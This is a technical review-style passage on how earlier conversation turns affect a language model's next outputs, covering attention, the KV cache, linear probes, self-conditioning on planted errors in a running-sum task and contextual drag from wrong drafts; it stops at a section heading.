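# How Earlier Conversation Turns Shape What a Language Model Says Next: Internal Representations and Their Measurement

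## How earlier turns reach the next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A chat model is a language model trained further on text laid out as dialogue. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks one that marks the end of the reply. The input at every step is the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies and any errors in them.

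Earlier replies can therefore change later ones. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "carryover effects" for cases where a behaviour, such as refusing a request or stating a false fact, becomes more likely because it has already occurred in the conversation. More broadly, carryover is any difference that earlier turns make to a later reply. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts turns this way, by analogy with chess moves. Users want much of this carryover, since a follow-up like "and in winter?" makes no sense without the earlier turns. It becomes a problem when an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely.

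### From a chat to one sequence of tokens

A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains the Transformers software library. The network has no separate channel for each speaker. Instead, a template joins the messages end to end and inserts control tokens between them, typically to mark where a user message starts, where an assistant message starts, and where a message ends. Before a new reply, the sequence usually ends with the marker that opens an assistant message. If the programmer leaves this marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

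The markers are conventions that a model learns in training, and they vary a lot between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model, but Mistral's format marks only where a user message begins and ends, while Zephyr's labels each speaker. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study that varies the role label around otherwise identical text, lists entirely different token sequences for the same role in different model families.

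Because nothing in this arrangement checks who wrote the text, an experimenter can place any text after the assistant marker, and the network will process it as it would its own output. Lampinen and colleagues rely on this when they give a model a replayed conversation, which is a dialogue written in advance and presented as if the model had taken part in it. A planted wrong answer and one the model wrote itself lead to the same internal computation if the tokens and everything before them are the same. Planted and self-written answers do differ in how likely the model was to produce them, which can matter when someone generalizes from planted errors to natural ones.

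### What the network computes at each position

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions at every position. Attention adds information from other positions. After that a feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, adds the result of processing that one position by itself. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out both steps; without the rescaling that precedes each of them, they are

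$$\hat h_p^{(\ell)} = h_p^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attention}\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_p^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_p^{(\ell+1)} = \hat h_p^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\hat h_p^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The hidden state $h_p^{(\ell)}$ is the vector the model holds for token position $p$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer only adds to this vector, so it is the sum of the original token vector and all the layer outputs so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. They point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some components do this. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

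Attention is the only one of these steps in which one position can affect another, so an earlier turn can affect a later reply only through attention.

The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture in question. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at the current position, compared with the key at an earlier position, gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value the head takes up:

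$$\alpha_{pj} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_p\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{i\le p}\exp\!\big(q_p\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad o_p = \sum_{j\le p}\alpha_{pj}\,v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The sums stop at $p$ because the causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Researchers say that a position "reads" an earlier one when its weight $\alpha$ there is sizeable. The keys determine where a head reads and the values determine what it moves, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable.

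If an attention head considers only three earlier tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Now suppose that the token with weight 0.67 is "Rome", the model's wrong answer, some turns ago, to a question about the capital of France, and that the user asks for the capital again. Without that history the model would give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1. Suppose further that the mixed vector, after passing through the remaining layers, adds 1.5 to the vocabulary score of "Rome" (the figure is invented for the example). Adding 1.5 to a score multiplies the token's odds by $e^{1.5}\approx 4.48$, so the new probability is

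$$\frac{0.1\times 4.48}{0.9+0.1\times 4.48}\approx 0.33 .$$

The probability of "Paris" drops to 0.67, but it is still the most probable token. A test that uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would show no carry-over here, although the wrong answer has become more than three times as likely. The chosen answer changes only if the addition exceeds $\ln 9$, about 2.2.

A full attention layer connects any two positions in a single step, however far apart they are, as Vaswani and colleagues emphasize. The model can therefore attend directly to a mistake in the first turn when it writes the thirtieth. Some current models restrict this access. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, according to Qasim and colleagues, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and the other five attend to everything. Information from a distant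 turn then has to reach the next token through those five layers or through the positions in between.

### Stored states and later corrections

Running the network on the full conversation for every new token would mostly repeat earlier computation. Software avoids this by storing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at each layer, in the KV cache, and computing only those of the new token. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that this works because, under the causal mask, a token's representation never changes once the model has processed it.

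The cache holds no information about the conversation beyond what is in the text, because keys and values are fixed functions of the hidden states, which are fixed functions of the tokens. Qasim and colleagues removed the cache from six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, recomputed everything from scratch, and got the same 30 tokens each time under greedy decoding. However, *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that 16-bit arithmetic rounds differently with and without the cache, which can change the generated text. Anyone comparing two conversation histories should therefore run both with the cache or both without it.

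The causal mask has a consequence that matters more for carry-over. The model computes the hidden states of an early passage without any information about what comes after it, and never goes back to revise them. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, exploited this by sending the same prompt twice in a row, so that the tokens of the second copy could attend to all of the first. Across seven commercial models, with reasoning switched off, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. One task gave the model 50 names and asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97% on it. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so extra length is not the explanation. (The mask is a design choice, incidentally. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) describes a variant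 that does update earlier keys as the text grows.)

When a user writes "no, that's wrong, it is Paris", the stored states of the earlier "Rome" do not change. The correction can act only through the states of its own tokens and the tokens after it, which can combine both statements. Whether later text draws on the old states or the new ones is an empirical question. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) studied it with sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where a reader first takes the deer as the thing hunted and has to give this up at "ran". In 22 models, such a sentence made the model more inclined to take the noun in a new, unrelated sentence as an object. The effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the noun really is an object.

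To locate the source of the effect, Ding used activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with states from another. The replacement states came from the same sentence with a comma after "hunted", which makes "the deer" a subject from the start. Replacing the states at "the deer" left 37% of the effect on average across nine models, and almost none in the two largest, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" left all of the effect. The later text depended on states the model had computed before the misreading became apparent, even though more recent states with the correct reading were available.

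Plain corrections gave a similar but less uniform result. Ding's 200 test items had the form "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". The control mentioned Thursday just as often, but as the day of a dinner. Compared with that control, the withdrawn value (Thursday) gained 0.6 to 2.3 nats on the correct one (Monday) in eight of nine models. A nat is a unit of log-odds, so these gains are on the same scale as the 1.5 in the Rome example, where they would give "Rome" a probability between 0.17 and 0.53. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which moved away from the withdrawn value.

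Ding then blocked attention between chosen positions, a method known as attention knockout. In three models, the answer position attended directly to the overridden statement. In the other six, blocking attention from the answer position to that statement changed nothing, and the old value stopped influencing the answer only when Ding also blocked attention to the statement from all later positions. In those models, the old value had already spread into the states of later tokens, including those in the correction. Ding used plain text without chat markers, so these experiments don't measure carry-over between turns, but the attention mechanism is the same.

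Because earlier content spreads into later states, an edit to the context also makes the cached states after it out of date. In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when software replaces a passage in the middle of a long context but keeps the cache for the unchanged text after it. They compared the cached value vectors with freshly computed ones by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.68 to 0.75 just after the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the text. Even so, recomputing a few distant blocks that received a lot of attention restored the exact correct continuation in a further 10 to 14 percent of cases. A small difference in a state can have a large effect if later positions attend to it heavily. An experimenter who deletes an earlier reply must run the rest of the conversation through the model again, or traces of the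 deleted text will remain.

### Directions, probes and steering

A hidden state with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. Researchers often find that a property, such as whether a statement is true, varies along a single direction, called a concept direction, in that space.

Lampinen and colleagues find one for factuality by giving a model yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". They take the hidden state at the answer token and fit a logistic regression on 90% of the questions, keeping the rest for testing. The result is a linear probe, a simple classifier of the form

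$$P(\text{factual}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the fitted vector $w$ is the concept direction. Simhi and colleagues do without a fitted classifier. They average the hidden states at the first token of each reply, separately for replies that show a behaviour and replies that don't, and work with the two averages.

The same vectors can also be used to intervene through steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state during a run, $h' = h + c\,w$, and seeing whether the output changes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces the use of these vectors for both measurement and control through several earlier studies. The control can be unreliable, since Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

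*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a probe's high accuracy means a property is decodable from the activations, but leaves open whether the model's decisions depend on that property. For example, suppose that true and false statements differ along $w$, but every later matrix that takes input from the residual stream maps $w$ to zero. The probe would be perfect, but moving the state any distance along $w$ would not change a single output token.

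This happens in real networks, at least approximately. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the objects' tokens, yet swapping those tokens' states had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swapping flipped the answer, although probes recovered little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts an older remedy, the 2021 "amnesic probing" of Elazar and colleagues, which deletes the information a probe found and then checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information mattered to the task.

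In Ding's study, a probe identified from a noun's hidden states whether the model had treated the noun as subject or object, with 96 to 99 percent accuracy in all seven models tested. Moving the states along the probe's direction weakened the effect on later text more than random directions did, but only in three models. In six, it weakened the effect less than replacing the states outright. The direction captures part of the information the model uses to generate later text, and the rest lies elsewhere in the vector.

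Correlations between hidden states and behaviour require the same caution. If a certain pattern in the hidden states is more common in conversations with more errors, the pattern may cause the errors, or the topic may cause both. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the state while keeping the text fixed, then compare the effect with that of an equally large change in an arbitrary direction.

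### Copying, inference and premises

Earlier turns affect the next token only through attention. There are at least three candidates for what attention carries.

One way earlier turns affect the next token is through copying. An earlier "Rome" makes the token "Rome" more likely because some attention heads find earlier text that resembles the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Elhage and colleagues named one type of these heads induction heads. Copying doesn't require the model to represent France or whether the earlier text was true.

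The model may also infer what kind of conversation it is in. In the training data, text that gets the capital of France wrong tends to come from a careless or joking source, which will probably get other things wrong too. A model that has learned this pattern might then get the capital of Spain wrong, even if no earlier turn contains a wrong answer about Spain to copy. Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar explanation of their own results, in which the model takes on a role that the conversation suggests, but they say they have not established the mechanism.

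A model can also use an earlier claim as a premise. If an earlier turn wrongly named Rome as the capital, the model may answer "the Tiber" when asked which river runs through the capital. That reasoning is correct given Rome, so the error comes entirely from the earlier claim.

The examples suggest a test for each route. Copying should repeat the same words, inference about the speaker should produce unrelated errors, and a false premise should produce errors that follow from it. In practice the tests overlap. The answer "Tiber" could also come from association, because the word tends to occur near "Rome". Planting one wrong answer in a conversation supplies words to copy, evidence about the speaker and a false premise at once. The routes can operate together, and existing experiments only partly separate them.

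Ding's sentences partly separate two explanations of the effect. The model may have misread the test sentence, or it may have inferred that the writer leaves out commas, since the sentence lacks one that careful writers would include. Ding therefore made a version that still lacks the comma but replaces "the deer" with "they", which cannot be an object. Measured against that version, the effect fell from 0.72 to 0.47 nats, so about two thirds of it requires a noun that could be an object. Ding attributes the rest to the object that the verb had led the model to expect, though the inference about commas could presumably account for some of it too.

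Opposing effects can also hide each other. When Ding let the models write freely after these sentences, the share of sentences with an object from the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, was 17.6 percentage points lower than after the version with a comma, seemingly the opposite of carry-over from the misreading. This happened because the models imitated the odd construction, and up to 29% of the continuations reproduced it, without a comma or an object. Without those continuations, the effect of the misreading was positive in all 12 models Ding sampled.

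## Errors planted in a running sum

Language models often follow one mistake with another. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this within single replies in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. When the models judged their claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so the mistakes usually did not come from a lack of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes more that it would otherwise have avoided.

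A model's freely written text is only weak evidence that one mistake causes the next. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares neighbouring claims in long factual answers and finds that an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. But a model with little information about a topic will get several facts wrong even if no mistake influences another. Among answers with both supported and unsupported claims, where the model had information about at least part of the topic, the factor was only 1.08 to 1.71. Some of this remaining effect could still come from parts of the topic on which the model has less information. Planting the mistakes avoids this problem because the experimenter can change the history without changing the next question.

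### A sum with nothing to plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word. The model adds that word's number to a running total, which starts at 0, and replies with only the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the prompt, and no planning, because the user chooses the words. It tests only what Sinha and colleagues call execution, which means carrying out known steps.

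The seven models tested came from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models could look up words or add two numbers almost without error over long conversations, so neither step was difficult on its own. Accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers the user supplied directly, and much faster when they had to look up each number before adding it.

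To follow accuracy beyond the first mistake, Sinha and colleagues score each turn against the model's own previous total. Suppose that "river" stands for 12, "stone" for −7 and "cloud" for 30, and that the model slips in the second turn:

| Turn | Word and number | True total | Model's total | Change made by the model | Turn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river, 12 | 12 | 12 | +12 | correct |
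| 2 | stone, −7 | 5 | 6 | −6 | wrong |
| 3 | cloud, 30 | 35 | 36 | +30 | correct |

The third total is wrong, but the model correctly added 30 to the previous total, so the inherited error isn't counted again. If it were, every turn after the first mistake would be marked wrong however well the model worked, and the score could not show whether new mistakes were becoming more frequent. This rule excludes the false premise, one of the three routes described earlier, from the score by counting an answer as correct if it follows correctly from a wrong total.

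Inherited errors can last for many steps. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records, with the count rising by one in each reply. Shortly after step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in one reply before that reply entered the history. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. The turn score would mark those later steps as correct. When a reminder of the true count preceded each new message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

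Under this rule, a model that restored the true total by answering 35 in the third turn would be marked wrong, because it would have added 29. Apparent errors after a faulty history are unlikely to be such repairs if the model answers without reasoning first, since repairing the total at turn 100 would require adding up a hundred numbers at once. Under the same conditions, even Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B could not reliably handle two words in one turn.

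### Rewriting the history

Turn accuracy declines as the conversation gets longer, even under greedy decoding, so random sampling is not the cause. Sinha and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may do worse because the context is longer, or because the context contains its earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. An ordinary run cannot separate the two because length and mistakes increase together.

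Sinha and colleagues separated the effects of conversation length and earlier errors by replacing the model's replies with artificial ones. They kept the usual format, chose what share of the answers would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, mistakes cannot explain any decline since the first turn. Comparing equally long histories with different shares of errors isolates the effect of the errors.

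Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and each increase in the share of planted errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues plot these accuracies for each model and error rate but don't list the values, so the result is best read as a consistent ordering of accuracy by error rate.

Larger models were more accurate at turn 100 when the history was error-free, and the largest ones avoided most of the long-context loss. Planted errors still reduced their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues say in one place that self-conditioning increases with size and elsewhere only that it does not decrease. The weaker claim is safer, because a model that starts with higher accuracy can drop by more.

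However, length may not explain all of the loss with an error-free history. The totals also drift away from zero, typically to several hundred by turn 100, and adding to a three-digit number is harder than adding to a two-digit one. This doesn't affect the comparison between error rates at the same turn, as long as the planted totals are of similar size.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong replies in a simpler way. They repeated a multiple-choice question several times, each time with the same wrong answer from the assistant, and then asked it once more. Averaged over six sets of questions, the accuracy of three small models fell by 10 to 42 percent after one wrong reply and by 24 to 62 percent after five. The wrong answers were chosen at random, so they were often not mistakes the model would have made itself.

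Copying explains much of that result. On graduate-level science questions with four options each, 70% of Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers matched the planted one after two wrong replies, 90% after five and 99% after ten. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. In the running sum, however, the correct answer changes every turn, so copying an old wrong total is no use. Any effect of the planted errors there must come from something more general than a particular answer.

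Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model trained to predict likely continuations will continue an error-filled history with more errors. They compare the effect to the way a model's apparent personality can drift during a conversation, in this case towards one that makes mistakes. Their explanation matches the second route described earlier, an inference about the kind of text.

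Accuracy could fall even if the model inferred nothing about the source of the replies, because each correct turn in the history is also a worked example of the task. As the share of errors rises, the model has fewer good examples, and the connection between the words and the changes in the total becomes noisier. The experiment doesn't rule out this more modest explanation. A history with the same number of correct turns, but with irrelevant exchanges in place of the wrong ones, would help to tell the two explanations apart. The experiment shows that the content of earlier replies affects later accuracy, but it doesn't identify the internal mechanism.

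### Constant and rising error rates

How much does a rising error rate matter in practice? Sinha and colleagues start from the case in which it doesn't rise. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of all the others, and never corrects a mistake. The probability of $H$ steps without a mistake is then $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for $H$ gives the horizon length:

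$$p^{H}=s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With 99% accuracy per step and even odds of success ($s=0.5$), the horizon is $0.693/0.01005\approx 69$ steps. With 99.9% it is about 693. Close to perfect accuracy, $H_{0.5}$ is roughly $0.693/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a model can complete. The "illusion" in the paper's title refers to this: gains that look small on a single step can make a large difference to a long task. (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives 100 steps for the same 1% error rate. That is the average position of the first mistake, while 69 is the median.)

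Now suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each step because the context is getting longer. The rate is still only about 6% at step 100, but the model reaches even odds of having made at least one error at step 37, instead of step 69 with a constant 1% rate.

Self-conditioning works differently, because it needs a mistake to start from. Imagine a model with a 1% error rate while its history is clean and a 5% error rate after its first mistake. Its horizon is still 69 steps, since up to the first mistake it behaves exactly like the model with a constant rate. What changes is the number of mistakes. Over 100 turns it makes about 2.5 on average instead of 1, and by turn 100 the average error rate over many runs has risen to 3.5%. (The rates are invented for the example.)

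Self-conditioning therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B makes its first mistake so early. The explanation has to come from the long context, the growing totals and the model's ordinary error rate. Self-conditioning affects turn accuracy only after the first mistake, which is why the scoring rule matters so much. Serval also notes that the share of runs without a mistake falls steadily even when the error rate is constant, so a falling curve isn't evidence that the rate is rising.

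The assumption of a constant rate can also fail for reasons unrelated to the history. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, reports that errors concentrate on a few hard steps. An average accuracy of 99% may therefore not describe any single step well.

### Why thinking might help

Some models write out a passage of reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on in the Qwen3 models, the planted errors stopped having an effect. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. (This does not make reasoning models immune in general, as wrong drafts can mislead them on harder problems.)

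Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, shifts a model from continuing the context in the most likely way toward solving the task. The other is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn independently. In the passages they inspected, the models didn't refer back to earlier turns.

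The three conditions they tested differ in several respects at once:

| Model and mode | Trained thinking mode | Earlier reasoning in the history | Reasons before the new answer | Planted errors lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking off | yes | no | no | yes |
| Qwen3, thinking on | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gemma 3, prompted to reason | no | yes | yes | yes |

The first two rows use the same weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes both modes as part of a single model, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the chat template turns thinking off by putting an empty thinking passage at the start of the reply. The model does not resist earlier errors with thinking off, so training alone cannot have made the weights resistant to them. The removal of old reasoning also cannot be the whole difference between these rows, because neither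 history contains any. The rows differ in the reasoning before the new answer.

The smaller models further complicate the first explanation. Only the flagship Qwen3 models went through the full training process for reasoning. Models with up to 14 billion parameters learned both modes from the flagships through fine-tuning on examples and distillation, so reinforcement learning could have affected them only indirectly. In distillation, a small model learns to match a larger one.

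The Gemma 3 row shows that reasoning before the answer does not always prevent the drop in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues had to keep these models' earlier reasoning in the history. Without it, the models stopped reasoning after a few turns and gave bare answers like those in the history, despite the instruction to think step by step. This is itself a carry-over effect. The researchers therefore generated flawed reasoning for the planted turns, and accuracy fell again. The cause could be either the visible flawed reasoning or the models' lack of a trained thinking mode.

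The missing experiment would run Qwen3 with thinking on and leave the faulty earlier reasoning in the history. If accuracy then fell as the share of errors rose, this would indicate that removing the old reasoning protects the model, whereas stable accuracy would make training the better explanation. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) ran a similar test and found that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did about 3 to 5% better on multi-turn tool use when their earlier reasoning stayed in the context. Old reasoning is therefore not harmful in itself, but the reasoning in that test was the models' own and contained no planted errors.

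The content of a model's training may matter more than whether the training uses rewards. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models on either ordinary questions or questions preceded by planted errors, then tested the models after three wrong replies. On a benchmark about what people believe and intend, Qwen2.5-3B scored 40% before training, 48.5% after training on ordinary questions and 69% after training with planted errors. Training with planted errors mostly helped the models resist a bad context, and it didn't reliably make them better at correcting their own answers over several attempts.

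*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests a third explanation. Models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when someone else presents them. The study attributes this to ordinary fine-tuning sets, which contain almost no examples of a model correcting itself, whereas the data for reasoning models contain far more. Fine-tuning on 5,306 such examples reduced the problem by 76%. A Qwen3 model in thinking mode may therefore have had more practice at noticing errors. But the turn score would penalize the model for repairing a wrong total, so the stable accuracy in the running sum suggests that the model ignores the old errors.

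### Removing the history or checking it

If errors in the history do harm, one remedy is to show the model less of it. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma3-12B, and accuracy improved as they kept fewer. They take this as support for self-conditioning, but removing turns also shortens the context, so this test can't separate the effect of errors from the effect of length, as planting errors can. The remedy also depends on the task, because here the last total contains everything the model needs from the past, which is rarely true of an ordinary chat.

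*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* takes this approach to its limit. It splits the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, into minimal subtasks, gives each one to the model separately, and chooses among several answers by vote. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. The voting matters as much as the isolation, because a wrong result would carry into the next step just as a wrong total does in a running sum. According to *LEAD*, the weakness of complete isolation is that a model that sees no history can't notice earlier errors. With some lookahead, OpenAI's o4-mini solved a checkers puzzle up to size 13, while strict isolation failed beyond size 11.

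Another remedy is to ask the model to check itself. In each turn, Sinha and colleagues told the models to verify the previous total, and if necessary recalculate it from the beginning, before adding the new number. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved at all. They wrote long verifications and often made mistakes in them, sometimes in the arithmetic.

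### Beyond the running sum

Dialogue and agent tasks don't have a single correct total, so the evidence from them is less clear-cut. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine models over 36 turns of radio dialogue, with either their own earlier replies or the true ones in the history. On one measure of overlap with the real controller's words, true replies made no significant difference overall. On another, they helped all nine models, but only slightly. Having its own replies in the history therefore doesn't seem to harm a model under all conditions. The large gap appeared under a single, over-specified prompt. With their own replies in the history, the models got worse within the first ten turns and didn't recover. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a handoff that it handled correctly when given the true history.

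Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. They counted the annotated failures from three benchmarks in which the agent kept repeating a mistake or built on its own misjudgement. They estimated that this happened in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant).

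These shares are weak evidence about cause. The sample contains only failed runs, so we can't tell from it how often agents repeat a mistake and still succeed, and an agent may repeat an action simply because it can't find a better one. Sinha and colleagues point out that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is a matter of judgement, and give this as a reason for using an artificial task.

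Unlike an error in the running sum, which exists only in the conversation, an agent's mistake may remain in a file or database after the history is corrected. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value, the new model got 44% of the next entries right, compared with 50% when the history still showed the error. A truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

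The false record did harm even though it contained the right answer and no visible mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues leave open the possibility that models may use the history as a list of what remains to be done. If so, a record that shows the entry as finished would not prompt them to go back to it.

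## Wrong drafts that have been labelled wrong

When software prompts a model to revise its work, the context contains a failed attempt at the same question, often with a remark that it failed. In the running sum, by contrast, an old total was never a possible answer to the next question. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that reason at length can disregard a failed attempt, and found that they mostly could not. They use the term "contextual drag" for the effect of a wrong draft that makes similar errors more likely in a new solution.

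They tested 11 models on eight tasks. Four tasks are sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and HMMT, from 2024 and 2025). The others cover graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), reasoning about code (CRUXEval-I) and an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24. Because of the cost, they tested three proprietary models from 2025 on the mathematics tasks only.

Each prompt contains a problem and one or two wrong drafts. It instructs the model to go through each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, give a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", and then write a full solution, which may reuse sound ideas. The drafts are written-out solutions without the thinking that preceded them. They are in the user's message, so the effect is strictly within one turn. The model still attends to the draft's tokens when writing the new answer, as it would to those of an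 earlier reply.

### Choosing the problems

The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, which kept the errors plausible. A tested model therefore sometimes saw its own draft and sometimes another model's. Cheng and colleagues then selected only problems on which these three models had produced at least two correct and two incorrect answers, leaving 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 569 of the 2,629 questions in MMLU-Redux.

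Some selection was unavoidable, because wrong drafts can only come from problems that some model gets wrong. But selection also makes the drops larger than they would be on a whole benchmark. Qwen3-32B answers 92% of all MMLU-Redux questions correctly, but only 71% of the selected ones, and 41% of the selected ones after one wrong draft. If wrong drafts did no harm on the remaining questions, accuracy over the whole benchmark would fall by 6.5 percentage points instead of 30. The reported drops therefore apply to problems that a model solves only some of the time, which are also the ones where a second attempt is most useful. The AIME figures are also rough, because there are only ten problems and each accounts for ten percentage points.

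These are some of the scores, in percent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem:

| Model | Task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | AIME 2024 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | HMMT 2025 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
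| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 27.0 |

Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points or more, and the proprietary models lost little. These results don't reliably rank the models by robustness, because the problems were selected to be difficult for the open-weight models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro solved more than 90% of them without a draft. The Gemini models were also given drafts from weaker models, whose mistakes may have been easy for them to spot. Qwen3-8B's small gains on HMMT 2024 probably have a related cause, since even a failed draft from a stronger model can contain steps that a weaker model would not have found.

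The row for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needs a correction because most of the drop on AIME 2024 came from the instruction to check the draft. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction but kept the draft, and the model scored 41.3%. The draft alone lowered the score by about 11 points, and adding the instruction lowered it by another 24. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 show the same pattern. The cause is unclear, though it may be partly that checking makes replies longer. Other models behave differently. For Qwen3-32B, the instruction made little difference on AIME 2024, and on GPQA it raised the score after a wrong draft from 22.7% to 34.2%.

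The length of the prompt can't explain the losses. With a correct draft in place of the wrong one, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.1% on AIME 2024, well above its 51.9% without a draft. The model's tendency to draw on the draft therefore helps when the draft is right and does harm when it is wrong. More attempts don't remove the harm. The share of AIME 2024 problems that GPT-OSS-20B solved at least once in five tries fell from 83% to 40% after one wrong draft. When the same model repeatedly revised its own latest answer, its accuracy declined over the rounds, while a majority vote among independent answers kept improving.

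### Measuring the distance from a draft

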